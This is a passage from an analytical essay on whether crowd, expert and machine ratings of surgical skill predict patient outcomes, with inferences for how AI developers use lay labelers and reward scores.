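Speed could explain many of these results, even if crowds don't understand surgery. Skilled surgeons are usually quicker, and anyone can see when someone is working quickly. If crowds and experts both reward speed, their scores will agree.

The cataract study makes this a serious possibility. The experts' scores correlated at −0.927 with operating time, so time alone accounted for about 86% of the variation in them, compared with about 75% for the scores from the crowd of 300 people. But the more experienced surgeons were also much faster (training and operating time correlated at −0.855), so the experts may have been judging skill by signs other than speed.

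Kelly, Petersen and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Surgeon Technical Skill Perception*, separated speed from skill by changing the playback speed of videos. They took recordings of five obvious novices and five obvious experts moving pegs with keyhole instruments, and played them at nine speeds from 0.4 to 3.6 times normal. Forty crowd workers rated each version on four GOALS items, for a total between 4 and 20.

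Faster playback raised the scores. On average, doubling the normal speed would add about 1.8 points for the experts but only 0.6 for the novices, whose mistakes were still visible. The efficiency score might reasonably go up in a faster video, but the average of the other items, such as depth perception, rose almost as much. The surgeons' movements were the same in every version, so the rise in the other items looks like the halo effect. In a separate test, crowd workers could usually tell when a video had been sped up.

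The later experiment with 56 real operations found a much smaller effect. On a scale from 5 to 25, doubling the speed would add about 0.2 points for surgeons in the higher-scoring group and 0.3 for those in the lower-scoring group. That could still move a surgeon several places in a ranking, because most surgeons in the full collection had scored between 20 and 22. This time the higher-scoring group gained less, and at the fastest speed the two groups looked almost equally skilled.

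Crowds are probably reacting to visible pace rather than the length of the recording. In *A comparative analysis of video-based surgical assessment*, Barnhill, Kaplan and colleagues (2022) edited recordings of 18 operations in four ways, with median lengths from about 4.5 to 10.5 minutes. The median crowd score stayed between 15.7 and 16.0. This is weak evidence that short clips are good enough, because a crowd that gave almost everyone a 16 would produce the same result.

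So speed influences crowds, strongly in simple exercises, but they must also respond to other things. Crowd workers still noticed the novices' mistakes in the sped-up videos. In the cataract study, the length of the video alone explained about 86% of the variation in expert scores, and adding the crowd's scores raised that to about 92%. In the study by Laverty and colleagues, the crowd's scores correlated only weakly with the length of the operation (about −0.3, not statistically significant).

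Neither playback experiment used surgeons as raters, so it is unclear whether experts share the bias. In the esophagus study, where qualified surgeons did all the operations, the experts' GOALS scores had a correlation of only −0.19 with operating time. The cataract surgeons ranged from beginners to attending physicians, so time was a much better sign of skill. Speed may be a useful shortcut for telling beginners from experts but a poor one for comparing experts with each other.

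### Lay labelers of AI output

None of these studies involved AI, so their lessons for labelers are inferences. Rating a sewing exercise is most like rating qualities that anyone can see in an AI's answer, such as whether it is readable, follows the instructions or stays on the subject. Lay labelers should judge these well, especially when one answer is much better than another. They may judge better than experts whether an explanation makes sense to an ordinary reader, because experts can no longer read it as a beginner would.

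Lay labelers can probably also check for a specific item after some instruction. In Deal and colleagues' study, crowd workers who had watched a tutorial on the critical view of safety gave scores that correlated with the experts' scores at 0.89. A labeler could similarly learn to check whether a medical answer includes advice on when to seek urgent care, though an expert still has to decide that labelers should check for it.

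Lay labelers are a poor choice for judging whether a diagnosis is right, whether a legal argument would survive in court, or whether an answer leaves out something important. They are also likely to struggle to compare two competent answers that differ subtly. This could become a bigger problem as a model improves, because more comparisons will be between good answers, and labelers who were reliable at the start may become unreliable. The developer might not notice, because a large number of labelers would still produce a stable average.

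Lay labelers who score every answer too generously do little harm when training only compares answers to the same question. But calibration matters a great deal if the developer uses a fixed threshold, for example to decide which answers are good enough to train on. In that case, experts should first score a sample to help set the threshold.

A confident tone or length could influence ratings of written answers the way speed influences ratings of surgery. To test for this with a method like that of Kelly and colleagues, a developer can rewrite an answer to sound more confident without changing its content, then give the two versions to different labelers. If the confident version scores higher for accuracy, the labelers are rewarding the tone.

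## Whether scores predict what happens to patients

Comparing experts with crowds, or with each other, shows only whether they agree, and raters can agree closely about something that makes no difference to patients. Testing outcome validity, the degree to which a score predicts what it is meant to stand for, requires comparing scores with later patient outcomes, such as complications, repeat operations and deaths.

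### Telling novices from experts

Many studies of surgical rubrics use the easier test of whether experienced surgeons score higher than beginners. Researchers call this known-groups evidence. The first trial of OSATS relied on this evidence, comparing residents at different levels of training.

A rubric's ability to separate experts from novices is weak evidence that its scores predict patient outcomes. Experts are faster, more confident and older than novices, so a rubric that measured only speed would separate the two groups. A large gap between the groups is also little evidence that a rubric can measure differences among experts. A surgeon's age would separate experts from novices, but it wouldn't predict which of two 50-year-old surgeons has fewer complications.

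Failing the test is more informative than passing it. The crowd scores that Laverty and colleagues studied failed it. The scores had a standard deviation under 0.5 on a scale from 5 to 25, so they could hardly have separated trainees from practicing surgeons.

But even a failed known-groups test isn't conclusive, because experience can be a poor guide to skill. In a group of Michigan surgeons whose ratings did track their complications, the best- and worst-rated quarters had both been practicing for 11 years on average. Those ratings would have failed a known-groups test based on years in practice.

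### Twenty surgeons in Michigan

The Michigan ratings come from *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013), the best-known study of outcome validity in surgery. Twenty surgeons in a statewide improvement program each chose one recording of themselves doing a typical keyhole gastric bypass, which makes a small pouch from the stomach and connects it to the intestine. At least ten other surgeons scored each recording from 1 to 5 without knowing who was operating. The researchers compared the scores with results for 10,343 patients in an externally audited registry, adjusting complication rates for differences in patients' risks.

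The surgeons' average scores ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The table compares the five lowest-rated surgeons with the five highest-rated.

| | Lowest-rated quarter | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Repeat operation | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmission | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Death | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

Patients of the lowest-rated surgeons had nearly three times as many complications as patients of the highest-rated. The surgeons could be distinguished by a single recording each, even though their patients' operations took place over about six years. In an interview with Reames (2013), *Technical Skill and Surgical Outcomes*, Birkmeyer said he was surprised by how easily his team could measure skill and how strongly skill was related to outcomes.

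The study included more than 10,000 patients, but it compared only two groups of five surgeons, and anything else that set those groups apart could explain the difference. The death rates are particularly uncertain because so few patients died. Among 2,500 patients, about a quarter of the total, 0.26% would be six or seven deaths and 0.05% would be about one.

In a letter also titled *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, Dlouhy, Rao and colleagues (2014) objected that surgeons perform gastric bypass in a fairly standard way, so the finding might not hold for operations where techniques vary more. The Michigan program later tested how far the finding extended.

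### The same program, other results

*Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* (Scally, Varban and colleagues, 2016) examined 3,631 of the 20 surgeons' patients a year after their bypass. Patients of the best-rated surgeons had lost 67.2% of their excess weight, compared with 68.5% for patients of the worst-rated. Sleep apnea and high blood pressure went away about equally often in the two groups. Diabetes went away more often in patients of the worst-rated surgeons (78.8% against 72.8%), though this was one of several comparisons and may be due to chance.

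The ratings predicted how often the operation harmed patients in the short term, but not how well it achieved its purpose of helping them lose weight and improve their health. One reason may be that weight loss depends on what patients eat and how surgeons choose to construct the bypass, neither of which reflects dexterity. The follow-up was also incomplete, with about a third as many patients as in the complication study.

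The program then tested whether surgeons' bypass ratings predicted complications after another operation, sleeve gastrectomy, which removes most of the stomach and leaves a narrow tube. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) grouped 20 surgeons by their bypass ratings and compared complications after their sleeve operations. The top-rated surgeons were faster at this operation too, but their patients were no safer. Complication rates were 5.7% for the top quarter of surgeons, 6.4% for the middle half and 5.5% for the bottom quarter.

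Ratings still didn't predict overall complications when the raters watched the sleeve operation itself. For *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (2019), Varban, Thumma and colleagues had surgeons rate sleeve recordings from 25 other surgeons. The ratings ranged from 2.73 to 4.60, but their correlation with overall complications was 0.21, so better-rated surgeons had slightly more complications, if anything. With 25 surgeons, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.56, which leaves room for a small benefit from skill but not a large one.

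Some complications were less common among patients of the top-rated quarter of surgeons. Bleeding occurred in 0.85% of their patients, compared with 1.27% for the bottom quarter, and repeat operations in 0.24%, compared with 0.92%. Poor technique could plausibly cause both. But 83% of the top-rated surgeons reinforced the line of staples that closes the stomach, and none of the bottom-rated surgeons did. If the reinforcement prevented the bleeding, a less skilled surgeon could get the same benefit by reinforcing the staples too.

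A sleeve gastrectomy is easier than a bypass, and serious complications were rare whoever operated, so differences in skill may have had little effect. The Michigan results suggest that whether a rubric predicts outcomes depends on the operation and the outcome measured. The same kind of rating predicted complications after bypass but not after sleeve gastrectomy, and even after bypass it didn't predict weight loss.

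### Colon operations in Illinois

The review by Woods and colleagues includes results from an Illinois program that repeated the Michigan design with keyhole removals of the right side of the colon. Seventeen surgeons from 11 hospitals each submitted one recording. At least ten peers and two experts scored each recording after watching a sample video that illustrated different skill levels. Complication rates after colon operations were 20.6% for the lowest-scoring surgeons and 15.5% for the highest-scoring.

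The scores accounted for about 26% of the variation in complication rates among the 17 surgeons. This doesn't mean that poor technique caused 26% of the complications.

The Illinois researchers also tried to rule out that high-scoring surgeons had better results just because they worked in better hospitals. If that were the explanation, the scores should predict all kinds of complications. They made one list of problems that a surgeon's technique could cause, such as bleeding and wounds that reopened, and another of problems it probably wouldn't cause, such as pneumonia and heart attacks. The scores accounted for 20% of the variation in problems on the first list and 3% on the second.

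Comparing skill-related complications with unrelated ones is a good test, but 17 surgeons are too few to make it decisive. Each extra point on the skill score was associated with a rate of skill-related complications 3.9 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval, 0.3 to 7.5 points lower). The rate of unrelated complications was 1.4 points lower (95% confidence interval, 5.4 points lower to 2.6 points higher). The two intervals overlap so much that the real effects could be the same.

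The four surgeons in the low-scoring group performed only 26 of the 1,120 colon operations, while the five in the high-scoring group performed 642. Twenty-six operations are too few to establish a complication rate, so the researchers' statistical model pulled the estimates for surgeons with few cases toward the value predicted from data on the whole hospital network. The 20.6% figure therefore depends heavily on the model.

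In contrast to the Michigan findings, the colon scores also predicted complications across all the operations these surgeons did. This is weaker evidence than it first appears that skill carries over to other operations, because colon operations made up more than a third of the total and the published tables don't give separate results for the rest.

### What else sets high scorers apart

In nearly all of these studies, the surgeons with better scores also operated more often. The best-rated quarter of the Michigan bypass surgeons did 240 weight-loss operations a year, and the worst-rated quarter did 105. In the later sleeve study, the figures were 224 and 73 sleeve operations a year.

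Practice may make surgeons more skillful, and their skill may prevent complications. In that case, the score measures something that protects patients. But busy surgeons may also work with more experienced nurses and anesthetists, in hospitals that are better at caring for patients after surgery. With about 20 surgeons, no statistical adjustment can reliably separate these explanations.

A patient can use the score to choose a surgeon whichever explanation is right, but the explanation matters to somebody who wants to improve surgeons by raising their scores. If high scores only indicate a good hospital, a surgeon could learn to score higher without making any patient safer. A developer who uses a score as a reward is in the same position, since training raises the score directly.

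The choice of patients can also distort the results. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* (2024), by Wang, Wilder and colleagues, compared peer ratings of ten Michigan surgeons with outcomes for their patients, who had part of a kidney removed because of a tumor. For each extra point on the five-point scale, the share of operations that left cancer at the cut edge was 8.2 percentage points lower, and the readmission rate was 5.7 points lower. But the share of operations in which the surgeon clamped off the kidney's blood supply for over 30 minutes, which surgeons try to avoid, was 9.4 points higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that the higher-rated surgeons received more difficult cases.

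The confidence intervals are implausibly narrow. For cancer at the cut edge, the interval runs from 7.2 to 9.2 points. If the calculation used ten data points, one per surgeon, an interval that narrow would require skill to account for about 98% of the differences between the surgeons' rates. More likely, the calculation counted each patient as separate evidence about skill, although all of a surgeon's patients share one score.

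Surgeons also choose whether to take part. Birkmeyer told Reames that persuading surgeons to submit recordings was the hardest part of his study, because being judged by peers is threatening. In the kidney study, 14 surgeons volunteered from a program with more than 150 urologists. If weaker surgeons tend to stay away, the volunteers will be more alike in skill than surgeons in general, and any link between skill and outcomes will be harder to detect.

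Scores also depend on which recordings are rated. Surgeons who pick their best work show what they can do rather than what they usually do. This would probably weaken the link between scores and outcomes, since a surgeon who is excellent on a good day but careless on most others would look better on video than in their patients' results. In Illinois, the participating surgeon was the main operator in only 12 of the 17 recordings, so the other five scores must partly reflect someone else's skill, probably a trainee's.

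### Scoring the operation each patient had

Researchers can avoid relying on one chosen recording by scoring each patient's operation. One study did this for 61 keyhole operations to remove part or all of a cancerous stomach. According to *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology*, the odds of a major complication were 6.5 times higher when the operation had an OSATS score of 29 or less out of 35. The confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 26.4, so the effect could be modest or very large. The study had three surgeons and one rater.

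A Dutch training program has since provided larger samples. Its surgeons were learning to perform pancreatoduodenectomy with a robot. This operation removes the head of the pancreas and part of the gut. The surgeon then reconnects the bile duct, the pancreas and the stomach to the intestine, and any of these joins can leak or work badly.

In *Video Grading of Bile Duct Anastomoses During Robotic Pancreatoduodenectomy Predicts Bile Leak* (2025), Zwart, van den Broek and colleagues scored 259 recordings of the bile duct join on six OSATS items, giving each recording a total between 6 and 30. Serious leaks followed 10 of the 195 operations that scored above 21 (5.1%) and 8 of the 64 that scored 21 or less (12.5%).

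This result calls for caution because the researchers tried several cutoffs and chose the one with the biggest effect, which makes a difference this large more likely to appear by chance. They report a P value of 0.013, but a standard chi-square test on the published counts gives about 0.04, even assuming they had fixed the cutoff in advance. A second grader scored 65 of the recordings, and the two graders' totals had a correlation of only 0.255.

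The same program studied the join between stomach and intestine in *Video Assessment of Surgical Performance in Robotic Gastroenterostomy During Pancreatoduodenectomy* (2025), by Zwart, van den Broek and colleagues. After this operation the stomach sometimes empties too slowly for the patient to eat normally. That happened in 11.3% of the 71 patients whose operation scored above 25, and in 28.1% of the 121 others. The scores didn't predict leaks from the pancreas, bleeding or severe complications overall. This is roughly what one would expect if a score reflects how well the surgeon made that one join.

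The items that best predicted complications differed between the two Dutch studies. Gentleness with tissue was the best single predictor of slow emptying in the stomach study, but one of the weakest predictors of the most serious leaks in the bile duct study, where the two graders barely agreed on it (a correlation of 0.07). Gentleness may matter more for one join than for the other, but with graders this inconsistent, the difference could easily be noise.

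Scoring each patient's operation also allows the patient's anatomy to affect the score. A fragile or awkwardly placed bile duct can make a good surgeon look clumsy, and it may also be more likely to leak. The duct could then explain both the low score and the leak, even if the surgeon's skill made no difference. Zwart and colleagues found that the width and condition of the duct were similar in high- and low-scoring operations, but they couldn't check for every kind of difficulty.

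### Adding the studies together

Two systematic reviews summarize the evidence. One of them, *The association between video-based assessment of intraoperative technical performance and patient outcomes* (2022), covers 11 studies of eight operations. Better performance was associated with fewer complications in six of the seven studies that examined them, fewer repeat operations in three of four, and fewer readmissions in one of four. Results for outcomes after the first month were mixed. Because the studies differed so much, the reviewers counted results instead of averaging them. They judged five of the eight studies of short-term outcomes to be at high risk of bias.

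Woods and colleagues pooled the results of their seven studies. For complications of any kind, the odds ratio comparing the best-scoring quarter of surgeons with the worst-scoring quarter was 0.37 (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.66), meaning that the best scorers' patients had lower odds of complications. In one of the studies, from a British training program, 8.7% of patients in the group with passing scores had complications, compared with 25% in the group with failing scores, according to Grüter and colleagues. The seven studies do not include the two Michigan studies that found no benefit, one on weight loss and the other on whether bypass ratings carry over to sleeve operations.

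Woods and colleagues also pooled individual complications, and some of those results look far more certain than they are. For bleeding, the odds ratio was 0.66, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.68. An interval that narrow would normally require about 30,000 cases of bleeding, but the seven studies covered only 17,932 operations in total.

The interval is narrow because of the Knapp-Hartung adjustment, which estimates uncertainty from how much the studies' results differ. Only two studies reported bleeding, and their results were almost identical. If the two had equal weight, an interval from 0.65 to 0.68 would mean that their odds ratios differed by only about 0.002. If the odds ratios had been 0.60 and 0.73 instead, the average would be the same, but the interval would run from 0.19 to 2.3. Two small studies can easily match by chance, so the narrow interval gives almost no information about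 the true effect.

The pooled results for bowel obstruction and medical complications have the same flaw, since each comes from two nearly identical estimates. The result for repeat operations is more believable. It comes from three studies, with an odds ratio of 0.44 (interval 0.23 to 0.83).

The estimate for medical complications, such as pneumonia and kidney failure, also casts doubt on whether the scores measure only technique. Its odds ratio of 0.23 favored the better scorers even more than the odds ratio for bleeding. Poor technique could contribute to these complications by making operations longer, but better care on the ward would produce the same pattern. The Illinois comparison pointed the other way, so the question remains open.

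### Unreliable scores and narrow ranges

Studies can also miss a real link. If raters or complication rates are unreliable, the correlation between them shrinks, which statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of outcomes)

Researchers often consider the reliability of skill scores, but complication rates can be much less reliable. Suppose surgeons' true complication rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If each surgeon does 50 operations, chance alone adds an error with a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. Real differences between surgeons then account for 9 / (9 + 18), or a third, of the variance in the observed rates.

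Suppose also that the skill scores have a reliability of 0.80 and the true correlation between skill and complications is −0.60. The expected observed correlation would then be −0.60 × √(0.80 × 0.33), or about −0.31. With 20 surgeons, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 in either direction to be statistically significant, so a study of that size would usually miss a strong effect.

Despite attenuation, the true link may be no stronger than published results suggest. In this example, a study could reach significance only if chance pushed its correlation well beyond −0.31. If journals are more likely to publish significant results, published small studies will often exaggerate the observed correlation.

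A correlation also shrinks when the surgeons are too similar. If r is the correlation in a varied group, and u is the standard deviation of scores in a narrower group divided by that in the varied one, the correlation in the narrower group is:

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

For example, a correlation of −0.50 falls to −0.19 if the spread of scores is a third as wide.

The narrow range of scores is a serious problem for the clearest null result so far. *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes* (Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues, 2026) studied 164 robotic operations on the esophagus, stomach, liver and pancreas. At least two trained experts scored each operation on GEARS. About half the patients had a complication, and higher scores didn't predict lower odds of one. The odds ratio per extra point was 1.22, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.84.

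The average score was 19.9 out of 25, with a standard deviation of only 0.86. If the scores followed a bell curve, about three-quarters of the operations would fall within a point of the average. At the lower end of the confidence interval, an odds ratio of 0.81 per point, a surgeon who scored five points higher would have about a third of the odds of a complication. The study therefore can't exclude a large benefit from skill across a wider range of surgeons, but it does suggest that GEARS is of little use for telling these particular operations apart.

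Favazza and colleagues also adjusted for the length of the operation, which did predict complications. Poor technique may harm patients partly by making operations longer, which keeps patients under anesthetic for more time. Adjusting for length removes that part of the effect. But difficult operations take longer and cause more complications whoever performs them, so leaving length out would have been misleading too. A separate measure of each operation's difficulty would have helped, but the researchers didn't have one.

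### Rewarding outcomes directly

If scores predict outcomes so imperfectly, it is tempting to drop the raters and judge surgeons by their patients' results. The trouble is that each operation provides very little information. If a surgeon's true complication rate is 10%, the standard error of the rate observed over n operations is:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / n)

For a surgeon with a true complication rate of 10%, the standard error of the observed rate after 50 operations is 4.2 percentage points. This surgeon would be expected to have five complications, but has about an 11% chance of having two or fewer. A surgeon with a true rate of 5% has about a 10% chance of having five or more. Over 50 operations, the worse surgeon can therefore have the lower observed complication rate.

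Researchers would need about 435 operations by each surgeon to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% outcome rate from a 10% one at the usual significance level. The busiest Michigan bypass surgeons would take nearly two years to do that many, and the least busy about four. Surgeons in the kidney study did the operation a median of nine times a year, and at that rate they would need 48 years. Rarer outcomes are even less practical to compare, since telling apart death rates of 0.05% and 0.26%, as in the bypass study, would take about 5,500 operations per surgeon.

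By comparison, ten experts can score a single recording with a reliability of about 0.95, according to the earlier OSATS calculation. That figure applies only to their opinion of one operation and doesn't show that the opinion matters to patients. But it explains why surgeons still use judgment even though they ultimately care about outcomes.

Outcomes also depend on people other than the surgeon. *Variation in Surgeon Proficiency Scores and Association With Digit Replantation Outcomes* scores surgeons who reattach severed fingers by how their patients fared. The paper acknowledges that such a score reflects decisions before and after surgery and how well the team worked together, as well as technical skill. The score is reasonable for a hospital that wants to know how its patients will do, but it is less useful to a surgeon, who can't tell from a bad result what to change.

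Someone still has to choose which outcomes count. A reward for avoiding complications within 30 days would have favored the top-rated Michigan bypass surgeons, while a reward for weight loss after a year would have scored the top and bottom quarters equally. The best-rated kidney surgeons would have lost points for clamping the blood supply too long, perhaps because they took on the hardest cases.

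A surgeon may do only a few dozen operations of one kind in a year, but a model can answer thousands of medical questions in a day, so an AI developer could collect enough outcomes to compare two versions of a model. The developer would need to assign the people asking to the two versions at random and follow them up. Without random assignment, one version might seem worse only because sicker people used it.

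Using outcomes to train the model on individual answers is much harder. The kind of training described earlier compares several answers to the same question, but a patient can follow only one, so nobody would learn how the others would have turned out. The result may also take months to appear, and it will depend on the patient's doctor, illness and luck as well as on the answer.

A more practical approach is to use expert judgment as the reward and check it against outcomes. The surgical studies suggest how to design this check. A developer should include answers with a wide range of scores, but also test whether the score still predicts outcomes among high-scoring answers, because a well-trained model will mostly produce those. The developer should measure both the benefit the user wanted and any harm, and repeat the check for each important kind of task, since a score that predicts outcomes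 for one may not for another.

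## Scores produced by machines

Because expert ratings can take weeks to arrive and crowds struggle to tell competent surgeons apart, researchers have trained software to do the rating. A program can score thousands of recordings, but it usually learns from human scores and so picks up their weaknesses.

### From recording to predicted score

In *SurgSkill-Bench*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a typical system. They collected 214 clips of surgical training simulations, each about a minute long. At least two experts scored each clip from 1 to 5 on six OSATS items and wrote comments.

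The program takes 16 frames from a clip. A large video model, already trained on other footage, converts the frames into numbers that summarize what they show. A much smaller network then turns those numbers into six predicted scores. Programs for robotic surgery can use motion data alongside or instead of video, because the robot records the position, angle and speed of its instruments many times a second.

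The target for each item is the mean of the experts' scores. A formula called the loss measures how far the predictions are from the targets:

loss = average over the six items of (predicted score − mean expert score)²

In this case, the training algorithm goes through the clips 200 times, adjusting the small network to reduce the loss. The researchers then measure the program's error on clips they left out of training.

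Averaging the experts' scores hides any disagreement between them. Squaring the errors penalizes large misses heavily, so when the program can't estimate a clip's quality, it does best by predicting the average score. A program that has learned very little will therefore score everyone near the average.

### New recordings and new surgeons

Much of the early work used JIGSAWS, a public dataset released in 2014. According to *Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments* (2021), it contains video and motion data from eight surgeons who used a robot to suture, tie knots and pass needles on bench models, with up to 39 trials per task. Surgeons counted as experts if they reported more than 100 hours of robotic experience, and as novices if they reported fewer than 10. One surgeon scored every trial on six items adapted from OSATS.

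Researchers can test a program on JIGSAWS by holding out either one trial from each surgeon or every trial from one surgeon. In the first test, the program has been trained on other trials by the same surgeons. A surgeon's scores tend to be similar from trial to trial, so the program can do well by recognizing whose trial it is. It can't do this when all of a surgeon's trials are held out.

*Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery* (Hu, Ranne and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests for seven programs that predict OSATS scores during the operation, from less than two seconds of data at a time. The table shows four of them, with each program's correlation with the human scores and typical error in points (root mean squared error).

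| Program | Held-out trials | Held-out surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Video, basic network | 0.90, error 0.43 | 0.57, error 0.81 |
| Video, network with memory | 0.86, error 0.52 | 0.84, error 0.55 |
| Motion, network with memory | 0.64, error 0.89 | 0.61, error 0.88 |
| Motion, transformer | 0.56, error 0.85 | −0.01, error 1.00 |

The program that did best on held-out trials ranked sixth of seven on held-out surgeons. A hospital that chose a program by its results on held-out trials, the easier test, would therefore have picked one of the worst of the seven for assessing a new trainee.

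Even the harder test gives only rough results with so few people. JIGSAWS has two experts, two surgeons of intermediate experience and four novices. *Video-based surgical skill assessment using 3D convolutional neural networks* (2019) points out that when one expert is held out, the program has only one other expert to learn from. The paper concludes that JIGSAWS is too small for meaningful tests on held-out surgeons.

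Results on held-out surgeons have improved. *SurgFusion-Net* (He, Tesfai and colleagues, 2026) lists an early program whose rank correlation for suturing fell from 0.64 on held-out trials to 0.10 on held-out surgeons. The corresponding figures for the paper's own program are 0.91 and 0.84. But each surgeon did only about five suturing trials, and the paper reports the best correlation for each type of test, which may overstate the program's performance.

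*Technical skill assessment in minimally invasive surgery using artificial intelligence* (Pedrett, Mascagni and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies. Twenty-one used the JIGSAWS dataset, and at least three reported perfect accuracy in sorting its trials by skill level. Only 11 of the 50 used real operations, and only four tested their programs on outside data.

### Results in 2026

Newer datasets include more people. *Toward Cross-Rubric Surgical Skill Assessment via Joint Embedding Prediction* (Cheng, Abdul-Muhsin and colleagues, 2026) used 314 five-minute videos of 157 medical students suturing, which three raters had scored on eight OSATS items. The program learns from the rubric's wording as well as the scores. It represents the written descriptions of levels 1, 3 and 5 as points in a mathematical space, places each video among them, and assigns the nearest score. This suits OSATS because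 80% of the average ratings fell between the described levels.

The method also keeps some of the disagreement between raters. If all three raters score an item 3, the target is the description of level 3. If they score it 2, 3 and 4, the target is a blend of one-sixth level 1, two-thirds level 3 and one-sixth level 5. The mean score is 3 in both cases, but the targets differ.

| | Recordings | Raters | Test | Error on a 1–5 item |
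|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | 214 | Two or more | New clips | 0.15 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 314 | Three | New students | 0.45 |
| Hu and colleagues | 39 | One | New surgeons | 0.55 |

These are the best results from each study. The first two figures are mean absolute errors and the third is a root mean squared error, which is never smaller and is usually somewhat larger. The lowest error comes from the easiest test, because Dang and colleagues didn't have complete records of who performed each clip, so the same trainee may appear in both training and testing. They also report that choosing the 16 frames by how much the picture had changed, instead of at regular intervals, cut the error from 0.48 to 0.15, which is a surprisingly large gain.

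General-purpose AI models do much worse without training on surgical scores. In *How to "train" a surgeon?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had 17 general and medical models score keyhole gallbladder removals on GOALS. The best agreement with the human scores was a kappa of 0.14, and that model's average error was 0.81 points. Always guessing the most common score would have given an error of 0.63, lower than any model's, because most of the human scores were near the middle of the scale. An average error therefore means little unless researchers compare it with the error from such a guess.

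The same models also graded the critical view of safety. One model gave every recording the most common score for each criterion, which matched the human score 71% of the time but had a kappa of 0. Two others, GPT-4o-mini and Lingshu-32B, often marked criteria as met when the human scores were low. This is the more dangerous mistake in a safety check because it could clear a surgeon to cut while the anatomy is still uncertain.

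Several of these models were small or old by late 2026, but newer ones also have trouble with unfamiliar tasks. *X-AQA* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on about 40,000 examples of people performing skilled actions, from diving to suturing. The model's rank correlation with human scores was 0.61 on new examples from the datasets it had trained on, but 0.24 on JIGSAWS and a set of rehabilitation exercises, neither of which was in its training data. On those two datasets, the correlations for GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were between 0.19 and 0.32.

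### Comparing programs with human raters

A program might seem as good as an expert if its scores correlate with the experts' average as strongly as the experts' scores correlate with each other. But, as with crowds, matching an average is easier than matching a single rater. If two raters have a correlation of r, a third rater of the same quality should correlate with their average at about:

r / √((1 + r) / 2)

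In a study by He and colleagues, two trained surgeons scored parts of 37 robotic hysterectomies, and their scores had a correlation of 0.76. Given that level of agreement, a third surgeon's scores should correlate with the two surgeons' average at about 0.81. The program's scores correlated with that average at 0.83, so it did about as well as another surgeon might.

That is impressive for real operations, but the human correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.91. The researchers also split the recordings at random, and only 11 surgeons did the 37 operations, so the program was mostly scoring surgeons who also appeared in its training data.

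Disagreement between raters also limits how small a program's error should be, since a program can't predict raters' random errors on a new clip. When two raters differ only because of random error, the average squared error in their mean is a quarter of the average squared difference between them. In Dang and colleagues' study, the program with the 0.15-point error had a mean squared error of 0.05. With two raters per clip, that would require an average squared difference between raters of at most 0.2, equivalent to differing by one point on a fifth of the scores and agreeing on the rest.

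The experts may have agreed that closely, though published reliabilities for OSATS make that seem unlikely. Or the program may have learned to predict some of their errors. For example, if a strict pair of raters scored all of one trainee's clips, a program that recognized the trainee could predict the strictness too. Dang and colleagues plan to analyze agreement between the raters, which would help show which explanation is right.

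### Inheriting the raters' errors

A program can learn little from unreliable scores. *RAUL* (2026) makes this point about video from inside the urinary tract, such as the kidney stone recordings on which Conti and colleagues' experts hardly agreed. A program trained on the average of such scores would mostly fit noise.

Biases are harder to notice than noise. A program trained on JIGSAWS learns one surgeon's standards, including any that other surgeons would reject. Hu and colleagues note that evaluators often give similar scores across categories, so a program that outputs six scores may reproduce a halo effect while appearing to make six separate judgments.

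Ordinary testing can't reveal a bias of this kind, because the test scores come from the same raters as the training scores. If the raters give too much credit for speed, a program that does the same will match them better than one that judges skill correctly. Random errors in the test scores make a good program look worse than it is.

### Learning a shortcut

A program takes a shortcut when it relies on something that correlates with skill in the training data but isn't skill. Operating time is a candidate, since it alone accounted for most of the variation in expert scores in the cataract study.

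Cheng and colleagues tested how well time alone predicted the human scores on JIGSAWS. They trained their program on two OSATS items, then gave it the names and descriptions of six others to score. Its rank correlation with the human totals was 0.27 for suturing and 0.25 for knot tying. Ranking the trials from shortest to longest gave 0.34 and 0.72. The program hadn't used duration, because the researchers gave it no information about how long the trials took. A program that had this information could have matched the human rankings more closely without assessing any surgery.

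Shortcuts can stop working when conditions change. In *Spatial-temporal attention for video-based assessment of intraoperative surgical skill*, Wan, Peven and colleagues (2024) trained programs on 99 recordings of one step of cataract surgery, which a single expert had rated. They measured how likely a program was to rank a randomly chosen expert-level recording above a novice-level one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best programs scored 0.88 on held-out recordings from the same collection. On 51 recordings made at the same institution a few years later, the programs scored between 0.22 and 0.67.

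The later recordings were all of residents and lasted about six minutes on average, compared with two and a half for the originals. A program that had learned to associate long recordings or slow movements with poor skill would have been less accurate on them. But only five of the later recordings were expert-level, so the individual results are very uncertain. Wan and colleagues also didn't identify which cues caused the programs' errors.

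The researchers found that some programs gave weight to irrelevant parts of the picture, such as an empty corner. To correct this, they trained programs to focus on the instrument tips. This raised one program's result on the later recordings from 0.36 to 0.67, but another's only from 0.22 to 0.23.

Focusing on the right area doesn't guarantee accurate scores. The program by Cheng and colleagues focused on the instruments and thread more than twice as much as a comparison program did, but it ranked the JIGSAWS trials no better.

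### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a test gives a program information about the answer that it wouldn't have in real use. Some sports broadcasts, for example, show the judges' scores on screen, so Ding and colleagues covered the scoreboards in their skating and gymnastics videos to prevent the model from reading the scores.

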